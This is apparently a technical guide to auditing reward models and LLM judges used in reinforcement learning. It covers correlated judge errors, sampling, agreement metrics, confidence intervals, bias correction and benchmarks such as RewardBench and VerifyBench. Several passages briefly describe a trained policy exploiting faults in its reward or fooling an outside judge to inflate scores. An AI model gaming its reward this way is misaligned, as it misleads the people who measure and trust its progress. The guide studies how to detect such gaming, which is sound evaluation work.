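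If reviewers still disagree about an output after discussing it, the auditor should put it in a separate group, record how opinion was split, and measure accuracy only on outputs with a settled verdict. For the disputed outputs, the auditor can check whether the reward consistently favours one side and whether the designers wanted it to. If the designers have a preference, they can write it into the definition of success. Otherwise, a large reward difference between two defensible outputs trains the policy towards an opinion the designers didn't choose.

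### How many votes a panel really has

A panel of judges is a useful reference to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judges had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had 100 human labels, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

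For every two judges Kohli computed the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between their errors when each error is recorded as 1 and each correct answer as 0. If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two judges have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error of $n$ judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\,r)}{n}$$

With independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore as informative, by this measure, as a smaller number of independent judges:

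$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The average correlation between judges in the main experiment was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 votes. Adding more judges would barely help, because the effective number of votes, $n_{\text{eff}}$, cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the average correlation. For a correlation of 0.391, that limit is about 2.6.

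The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and an auditor who accepts unanimous verdicts without checking them would miss those errors.

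Kohli acknowledges that some of the "errors" on the sentence pairs may be defensible minority readings that the models share, but ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. Kohli also estimates that human panels carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but this is probably too high. Kohli drew labels at random from the pool for each item, which removes any habits that particular annotators share.

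Choosing one judge from each company does not make the judges independent. In Kohli's experiment, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Those two and GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.57, which gives a panel of three only 1.4 effective votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel uses newer models from the same three companies. They may be less alike on medical rubrics, but their independence can't be assumed.

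Human raters can catch errors that another model would miss. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of human committees and AI models correlated at 0.41, against 0.60 for the Sonnet and Gemini models with each other. On 12.7% of all items, the human committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Much of this advantage disappeared when raters saw a model's suggestions. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when Sonnet offered three candidate answers. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a causal test, but raters should still give their verdicts before they see the reward or any model's opinion, because the precaution is easy to take.

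### Re-scoring with another model family

Recent training papers use outside judges to look for bias that the policy and its training judge might share. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to talk with simulated dementia patients, with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as judge. They switched to Claude Opus 4.7 for the final results, so that a style common to Qwen models could not raise the scores, and added a further check with DeepSeek-V3.2.

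Changing the final judge protects the headline result from the training judge's bias but does not measure that bias. Measuring it requires both judges to score the same outputs under the same instructions, before and after training. If the training judge reports a gain of 20 points and the outside judge a gain of 5, most of the apparent improvement depends on which judge is used. Mahmoud and colleagues' design allows this comparison. However, both of their training judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4 on the panel. Recomputing the result without GPT-5.4 would show whether that overlap affects it.

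A gap between two judges' scores is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is evidence that there is none. Kohli's correlations imply that a judge from another model family will repeat many of the training judge's mistakes, so a gain that remains after re-scoring may still come from a bias they share. The trained policy may also have learned to fool the outside judge. A small set of expert verdicts on the same outputs is the best protection against a bias shared by all the models.

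### Which outputs to sample

The outputs should come from the policy. A reward that does well on a public collection of answers can still do badly on the answers it will have to score, which all have one model's style and mistakes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's outputs at both the start and end of training.

The early sample shows which errors training will first reinforce or punish. The late sample shows how the policy behaves after adapting to the reward, including any faults in the reward it has learned to exploit. Error rates can change greatly between the two. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That study compared different models, not stages of training, so it points to the risk but doesn't measure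 how much error rates change during training. Before training has finished, an auditor can approximate the late sample with a short trial run.

Hard prompts deserve extra weight for two reasons. In the same study, the judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Also, under GRPO, a false positive usually gets a larger advantage on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

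Outputs with the highest rewards also need extra attention, because training makes outputs like them more common. If the reward has an exploitable fault, the outputs that trigger it are likely to be among them. A checker that only accepts or rejects doesn't rank outputs, so the auditor can instead oversample accepted answers from prompts where most answers were rejected.

Oversampling distorts the overall error rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose the policy has produced 10,000 outputs, and 500 of them form the highest-scoring group. The auditor examines 100 from that group and finds that 20 do not deserve their scores, then examines 100 of the other 9,500 and finds 2. The raw rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%. Weighting each group by its true share gives

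$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.029$$

or 2.9%. Both the 2.9% and the 20% belong in the results, since the 20% describes the outputs that training will favour.

Some outputs should go to every rater. *SteuerLLM* (2026) audited an automated grader of German tax-law answers, using a sample that favoured statements with partial credit because they were the most informative. All three human evaluators graded 20 of the statements, about a fifth of the sample. Such an overlap lets the auditor measure how closely humans agree on the outputs under test, which is a safer ceiling for the grader than a figure borrowed from another task.

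## Measuring agreement, with worked numbers

Suppose that a policy writes one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and that a careful reference finds 300 of the answers right and 700 wrong. A checker judges the same answers:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Wrong | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Most agreement measures for accept-or-reject scorers are ratios of numbers in this table. They can give very different impressions of the same checker.

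### Accept-or-reject scorers

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the checker and the reference agree. Here it is (285 + 595)/1,000, or 88%. A checker that rejected everything would still be 70% accurate.

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, here 285/300, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 105/700, or 15%. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so J is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts answers at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to predict how fast a policy learns from an unreliable checker.

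Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 285/390, or 73%. The other 27% of accepted answers are wrong. This is higher than the false-positive rate of 15% because the policy wrote more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two unrelated raters with the same acceptance rates, then

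$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The checker accepts 39% of answers and the reference accepts 30%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.39 × 0.30 = 11.7% of answers and both would reject 0.61 × 0.70 = 42.7%, so $p_e$ is 0.544. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.544)/(1 − 0.544), or 0.74.

Now suppose the prompts are harder and only 5% of answers are right, but the checker's two error rates stay the same. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 are right and the checker accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 285 of the 1,900 wrong answers.

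| Measure | Question it answers | 30% right | 5% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do the checker and the reference agree? | 88% | 85.5% |
| True-positive rate | What share of right answers gets a reward? | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | What share of wrong answers gets a reward? | 15% | 15% |
| J | How much likelier is a right answer to get a reward? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | What share of rewarded answers is right? | 73% | 25% |
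| Kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance? | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Accuracy has hardly changed, yet three quarters of the rewarded answers are now wrong. Rejecting every answer would have been 95% accurate. Kappa has fallen by more than half even though the checker is the same, so kappa values can't be compared between datasets with different shares of right answers.

To compare checkers, an auditor should therefore use the true- and false-positive rates. Precision is the better measure of what training will reinforce on a particular set of prompts, but the auditor has to calculate it for the share of answers, $b$, that the policy gets right there:

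$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

J should not replace the two rates because it hides the balance between them. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.50. They also cite a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. The figures come from different test data, but they show how much the balance can affect precision. If 5% of answers were right, precision would be 12% for the verifier and 62% for the reward model.

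### Scores and rankings

Because reward models give scores rather than verdicts, auditors usually test whether they rank answers correctly. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, and it can be calculated for the checker too. Given one right and one wrong answer, and assuming independent errors, the checker accepts only the right one in 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% of cases and only the wrong one in 0.75%. In the remaining 18.5%, it accepts both or rejects both, which is a tie. Pairwise accuracy is 81% if ties count as failures and 90% if each counts as half a success, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

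Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold for acceptance. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as that threshold varies. At each threshold, J is the curve's height above the diagonal, which represents guessing. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a checker with only one threshold, the area is (1 + J)/2, which here is 0.90.

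This area is usually computed from pooled answers to different prompts, which can make a useless reward look good. For example, say half the answers are to easy prompts, where 90% are right, and half are to hard prompts, where 10% are right. A scorer gives every answer 1 if the prompt is easy and 0 if it is hard. It accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.80 and its area is 0.90, the same as the checker's. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing. For a reward used with GRPO, the auditor should compare answers to the same prompt.

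Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring of $N$ answers is right. It is a harder test than comparing pairs, because one overrated wrong answer is enough to make the choice wrong. Suppose one of four answers is right, the checker's errors are independent, and ties are broken at random. The checker picks the right answer 76% of the time. If one of 16 is right, it does so only 37% of the time, since on average it also accepts more than two of the 15 wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the part of the ROC curve near a false positive rate of zero limits the accuracy achievable with an imperfect verifier. That part adds little to the area under the curve, so two scorers with the same area can differ greatly in best-of-N accuracy when $N$ is large.

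If the reference gives grades or a full ranking, rank correlation measures how well the reward reproduces the order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank five essays A, B, C, D, E and the reward swaps A and B, nine of the ten pairs agree and tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Swapping D and E instead also gives 0.8, but only the swap of A and B changes which essay ranks first.

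Different measures can also rank judges differently. Gehrmann tested how well several language models judged whether a source article supported its summary. One model had higher accuracy than another (72.1% against 70.1%) but a lower Pearson correlation with human verdicts (0.42 against 0.45). High agreement between models also did not mean high accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but no model matched the human labels more than 74% of the time.

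Gehrmann also distinguishes agreement on individual outputs (segment-level) from agreement on the ranking of whole models (system-level). A scorer can rank models well but score individual outputs badly, because its errors on individual outputs may cancel out in a model's average. Training reinforces individual outputs, so an audit of a reward should measure segment-level agreement.

None of these ranking measures accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. If three answers to a prompt score 1, 2 and 3, GRPO gives the middle one an advantage of zero. If they score 1, 2 and 10, the order is the same but the middle answer's advantage is −0.58, so training discourages it.

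Scores are calibrated if the probabilities they imply match observed frequencies. For a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry model, the auditor can collect pairs of answers whose scores differ by about two points and check whether people prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 88% of them. For a judge that reports probabilities, the auditor can group answers by reported probability and compare each group's average with the share that is right. If the checker attached a probability of 0.9 to every answer it accepts, it would be overconfident by 17 percentage points, because only 73% of those answers are right. Changing the 0.9 to 0.73 would fix this on the original prompts but not on the hard prompts, where only 25% of accepted answers are right. Gehrmann notes that reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 leave calibration out.

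### Sample size and repeated answers

All these figures are estimates from a sample. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the rate is calculated from, which may be much smaller than the whole sample. The true-positive rate comes from 300 answers, so its interval runs from 92.5% to 97.5%. The false-positive rate comes from 700, so its interval runs from 12.4% to 17.6%. Combining the two uncertainties gives an interval for J of 0.76 to 0.84.

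On the hard prompts, 1,000 answers would include only 50 right ones, and the interval for the true-positive rate would extend about 6 points either way. The auditor would need 6,000 answers to find 300 right ones and match the original precision of 2.5 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers.

The formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. If the checker rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. A policy may produce hundreds of thousands of answers during training, so even a much lower rate could result in many false positives.

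These intervals also assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on several answers to the same prompt are not. For example, a checker that cannot parse square roots may reject every right answer to a prompt whose solution is $\sqrt{2}$. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56).

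The formula that gave the effective number of votes on a panel of judges also applies here. With $k$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by the design effect:

$$1 + (k-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.53 = 4.71$$

Eight verdicts on the same prompt therefore give as much information about the error rate as 8/4.71, or 1.70, independent ones, and 800 verdicts from 100 prompts give as much as about 170. For a checker with a 12% error rate, like the one in the example, the interval widens from 2.3 percentage points either way to 4.9. An auditor who can collect 800 verdicts would get the equivalent of about 520 independent ones from two answers to each of 400 prompts, and the full 800 from one answer to each of 800 prompts.

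The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin points out that some of the overall correlation may come from differences in prompt difficulty, not from a shared flaw in how the checker handles an answer form. This distinction matters for finding the cause, but it doesn't affect the width of an interval that pools the prompts. A greater concern is that Xin calculated the correlation from rule-based verdicts and answer keys, without the study's human labels. The 0.53 figure is therefore only a rough guide, because it may partly measure how similar the answers in a group were.

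An auditor can bootstrap over prompts instead of relying on a borrowed correlation. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recalculates the measure, and repeats this several hundred times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Xin notes that adding judges does not solve the problem, because the dependence is between answers.

### Correcting judge verdicts with trusted labels

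The checker accepts 39% of the policy's answers although only 30% are right. If its error rates are known, the true share follows from the acceptance rate. The checker accepts right answers at the true-positive rate and wrong ones at the false-positive rate, so with a share $b$ of right answers its acceptance rate $a$ is

$$a = b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

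$$b = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.39 - 0.15}{0.80} = 0.30$$

The correction divides by J, so it magnifies sampling error when J is small. It also works only if the checker's error rates are the same on the labeled sample and the answers being corrected. Suppose the policy learns a trick that raises the checker's false-positive rate from 15% to 25%, while the share of right answers stays at 30%. The checker now accepts 46% of answers, and correcting with the old rates gives 39%. An auditor would report a nine-point gain even though the policy had not improved.

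*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a statistical method that also includes the judge's two rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. This would help if, for example, a judge were reliable on short answers but unreliable on long ones, though each kind of output would still need enough trusted labels.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating the two rates. The auditor collects judge verdicts $\tilde{s}$ on a large set of $N$ answers, and both verdicts and trusted labels $s$ on a small set of $n$. The estimate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between labels and verdicts on the small one:

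$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

In the 1,000 labeled answers, the labels average 30% and the checker's verdicts average 39%, so the verdicts are 9 points too high. If the checker accepts 38.4% of another 20,000 answers from the same policy, subtracting those 9 points gives an estimate of 29.4%.

The small set has to represent the large one. If the policy improved until half its answers were right, and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the checker would accept 55%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 50%, but subtracting the old nine points would give 46%. It is safest to label a fresh sample whenever the policy has changed much, because neither correction works with old labels if the error rates have changed.

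Some methods need no trusted labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements of the same items. Without a correction, estimates from these imperfect labels were biased even when each source had a high F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent after accounting for observable features such as difficulty. That assumption is risky for AI judges, since the nine judges in Kohli's panel were worth only about two independent votes.

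### How many labels a judge can save

A correction removes the judge's bias, but the trusted labels still limit how certain the result can be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a judge can help. If $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, then $n$ labels combined with any number of verdicts are worth at most

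$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels alone. Reaching this limit takes a refined version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In the original example $\rho^2$ is 0.565, so 1,000 labels could be worth up to 2,300.

Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels required. The limit doesn't apply to the example because the checker agrees with the truth on 88% of answers, while the policy is right on only 30%. If the policy were right 95% of the time, the same checker would agree with the truth on 94.5% of answers, and 1,000 labels would be worth about 1,600.

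The limit also applies to the hard prompts, because the algebra is the same if "right" and "wrong" are swapped. On those prompts, 95% of the answers are wrong and the checker agrees with the truth 85.5% of the time. Combined with the checker's verdicts, the 1,000 labels would give only about as much precision as 1,250 labels alone. Right answers are also hardest to find on these prompts.

The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, randomly sampled answers, and an unbiased estimate that uses no information about individual prompts. Comparing judge and model also makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking is much easier, a judge can be far more accurate than the model and save more. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's errors can raise the limit from 2 to $2/\epsilon$. Sampling separately from different kinds of prompt could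 also help, but in their experiments it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for the strongest models.

Their tests on real models agreed with the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts never more than doubled the value of a label, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot replies, the value of a label nearly doubled for some models but never fully doubled for any.

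High agreement doesn't guarantee a large saving or a small bias. If the agreement rate is $r$, the judge's average score can be too high or too low by up to $1-r$. A judge with 88% agreement could overrate one model by 12 points and underrate another by 12, which could reverse their order even if their true scores were more than 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case in which a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, the models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

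### When a judge can replace a human rater

Accuracy, kappa and correlation have no natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with individual human raters and gives a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled.

The auditor leaves out one rater at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining raters. On each item, whichever matches more of the remaining raters has the advantage, and a tie counts for both. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if a statistical test supports

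$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other raters 12 times, the omitted expert is closer 20 times, and they tie 68 times. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. At the usual 5% level, before the correction for several tests, the judge passes against this expert with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results.

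Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but results varied within a single task. When judging pictures of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour features but did poorly on shape. Newer models may well do better, but a pass on one criterion would still be poor evidence about another.

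The test also uses the other raters as its standard, so a judge that always gave the majority's answer would get the highest possible score, even where the majority was wrong. If the raters disagree a lot, the comparison becomes noisy and even a good judge will probably fail. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful when it exposes unclear instructions, but think truly subjective tasks need a different method.

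Large labeling projects often divide items among many people, so raters may share too few items to be compared one by one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to this case. It repeatedly samples items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of the labels with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-data setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

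## Screening reward models and judges on public benchmarks

A public benchmark for scorers is a set of prompts with answers already labelled for quality. Its leaderboard ranks reward models and judges by how often they agree with those labels, so an auditor can use it to narrow the choice before labelling any of the policy's own outputs. On some benchmarks the scorer picks the best of several answers, while on others it accepts or rejects a single answer or finds a faulty step. A good score is most informative when the benchmark task resembles the scorer's job in training the policy.

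### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024. It was the first benchmark for reward models and became the most widely used. Each item pairs a good answer with a bad one, and the score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model rates the good answer higher. Random guessing scores about 50%. The prompts came from existing tests of language models.

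*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of those prompts with new ones. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. Malik and colleagues made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests. In five of the six domains, the scorer chooses among four answers, only one of them good, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

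| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer good | Who or what checked the labels | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two AI judges, which had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then a person | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It is correct | A majority vote of models, then a person | 77.6 |
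| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires | GPT-4o, then a person | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | Nobody item by item, because the bad answers respond to altered prompts | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | A person | 81.2 |

The last column is for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, 84.1, when Malik and colleagues published their results. The best general-purpose model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5. Newer scorers may well have higher averages than both.

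Scores were about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, partly because the good answer has to beat three bad answers instead of one. A reward model that prefers the good answer in 90% of comparisons with a single bad answer would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons share the same good answer, so the format lowers scores by somewhat less than that. Harder prompts probably account for much of the rest of the drop.

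The average gives every domain the same weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. It also hides large differences between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 in mathematics, 12 points more than the overall leader, and 80.5 on Focus, 18 points less. The mathematics score is therefore more useful than the average to a developer who needs a reward for mathematics. Small gaps in the average are weak evidence that one model is better, because with this many prompts, sampling error alone is about two points either way for the leader, and the runner-up was only two points behind. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompts on each AI judge, one for picking the best of the four answers and one for rating each answer, and reported the better result. That gives judges a slight advantage over reward models, which had one attempt.

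The Ties domain tests how a scorer handles questions with several correct answers, which a choice among four answers can't show. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good scorer should place all of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one. The domain therefore tests both accuracy and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones, as it should be.

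Suppose a reward model gives red 9, green 5, violet 4.5 and brown 4. It ranks the three correct answers above brown, the wrong one, but the correct answers differ by up to 4.5 points, while violet beats brown by only 0.5. GRPO would give red an advantage of +1.70, green −0.32, violet −0.57 and brown −0.82, so training would discourage two correct answers and push the policy towards always naming red.

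### Separating style from correctness

A scorer can pick the good answer for a bad reason, such as its length or number of headings. *RM-Bench* (2024) was designed to expose this. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect answers. Each set of three contains a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs, which fall into three groups.

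| Group | Correct answer's style | Scorer that reads only content | Scorer that sees only style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | The same | 100% | 50% |
| Hard | Simpler | 100% | 0% |

An average over the groups can hide the fault, so the hard column is the one to read. A scorer could average 72% by getting 72% in every group, or by getting 95%, 75% and 46%. The second scorer would teach a policy to pad its answers, because it prefers an elaborate wrong answer to a simple correct one more than half the time. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is better evidence that the fault is common than that a current model has it.

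JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in 2024, asks a judge to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Its questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and have answers that can be checked. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, so they look much alike, whereas a benchmark that turns style against the scorer makes the incorrect answer look better. For example, two answers to a question about marbles might have the same layout and tone, but one counts three red marbles out of six and the other three out of nine. *AdaJudge* describes JudgeBench as a test of objective correctness, not of preference.

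Poor scores on the two benchmarks can call for different remedies. A judge that does badly on the hard pairs but well on JudgeBench can probably tell correct answers from incorrect ones when style isn't a distraction, so developers could try to correct its style preferences. A judge that does badly on JudgeBench may be unable to solve the problems, and changing its instructions is unlikely to help much.

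### Judges that have the answer key

Much training on mathematics and science uses a judge that decides whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. Two unrelated benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, test such judges.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from 41 public datasets and its answers from 22 models. At least two people checked each answer, and another settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among four answer types (numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text), and each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. Because half the answers are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one.

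Scores for each answer type matter as much as the overall score. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, scored 67% overall, with 86% on numbers but only 55% on multiple choice and 52% on text, where it was barely better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 93% overall but 78% on equations. Judges often rejected lists of values that were in a different order from the key, or expressions that hadn't been simplified.

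Much of the accuracy depended on the answer key. When Yan and colleagues withheld it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Conventional reward models, which are not given a key, had similar difficulty. The one with the highest score on the original RewardBench, 93.3%, chose the correct answer in only 63.5% of these pairs. A specialised reward model that scored 82.1% on RewardBench chose correctly in 78.0%, so anyone using the general leaderboard to choose a reward model for reasoning problems would have picked the worse of the two.

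A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 answers on which two of five strong judges had disagreed with the other three. At most three of the five can have been right about any item, so their average accuracy on those verdicts can't exceed 60%, however good the judges are. Their published average is 60.6%, presumably because verdicts vary slightly between runs. This limit makes it unfair to compare the five with judges that took no part in choosing the items, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 87.9%. That is the joint highest result, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 72.4%.

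The hard set is also unbalanced, with 709 incorrect answers out of 1,000. A judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o's 72.6%. Math-Verify's score rises from 67% on the ordinary set to 76% on the hard set, probably because a strict checker scores better when most answers are wrong.

The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B wrote all the answers, which average 4,553 tokens and often contain false starts and corrections. Two annotators labelled each answer and a reviewer checked the labels. They marked a solution wrong if it reached the correct result but then stated a different final answer.

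Li and colleagues also tested each judge on either the whole solution or only the final answer, with an output limit of either eight tokens or about 4,000. Qwen3-14B could not produce a valid verdict in eight tokens, but with 4,000 tokens and the whole solution, it had the highest overall accuracy of any judge in that setting, 91.1%. A judge's leaderboard score therefore depends on its prompt, input and output limit, so an auditor should test a judge with the settings that training will use.

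Overall accuracy can also hide how strict a judge is. xVerify-8B-I, a model trained to compare answers with a key, was 81.6% accurate in mathematics but accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers. Li and colleagues found that specialised models were typically strict in this way, while general models accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect.

### An accuracy level for training

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts what happens when a judge supplies the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, and changed only the scorer between runs. Besides Math-Verify, they used four language models as judges:

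| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80% | 0.90 |

Gupta and Joshi then tested the policies on three mathematics benchmarks. In their summary, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

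No judge in the experiment scored between those figures, so the result doesn't show whether 85% is enough. The experiment also covered only one small policy and one subject. The judges differed in more than accuracy, since the weaker ones may have made errors that were easier for the policy to exploit. The result for the judge at 81% is more useful, because that judge accepted correct answers far more often than incorrect ones on the benchmark but still did harm when used as a reward. An auditor can reasonably treat 81% as a warning, but 92% is not a safe pass mark for other policies or tasks.

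### Correct answers with a wrong step

None of these tests is enough for a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and a policy has to find the probability of drawing a red one:

1. The probability is the number of red marbles divided by the total.
2. That is 16/64.
3. Cancel the 6 in the top number with the 6 in the bottom number, which leaves 1/4.
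4. The answer is 1/4.

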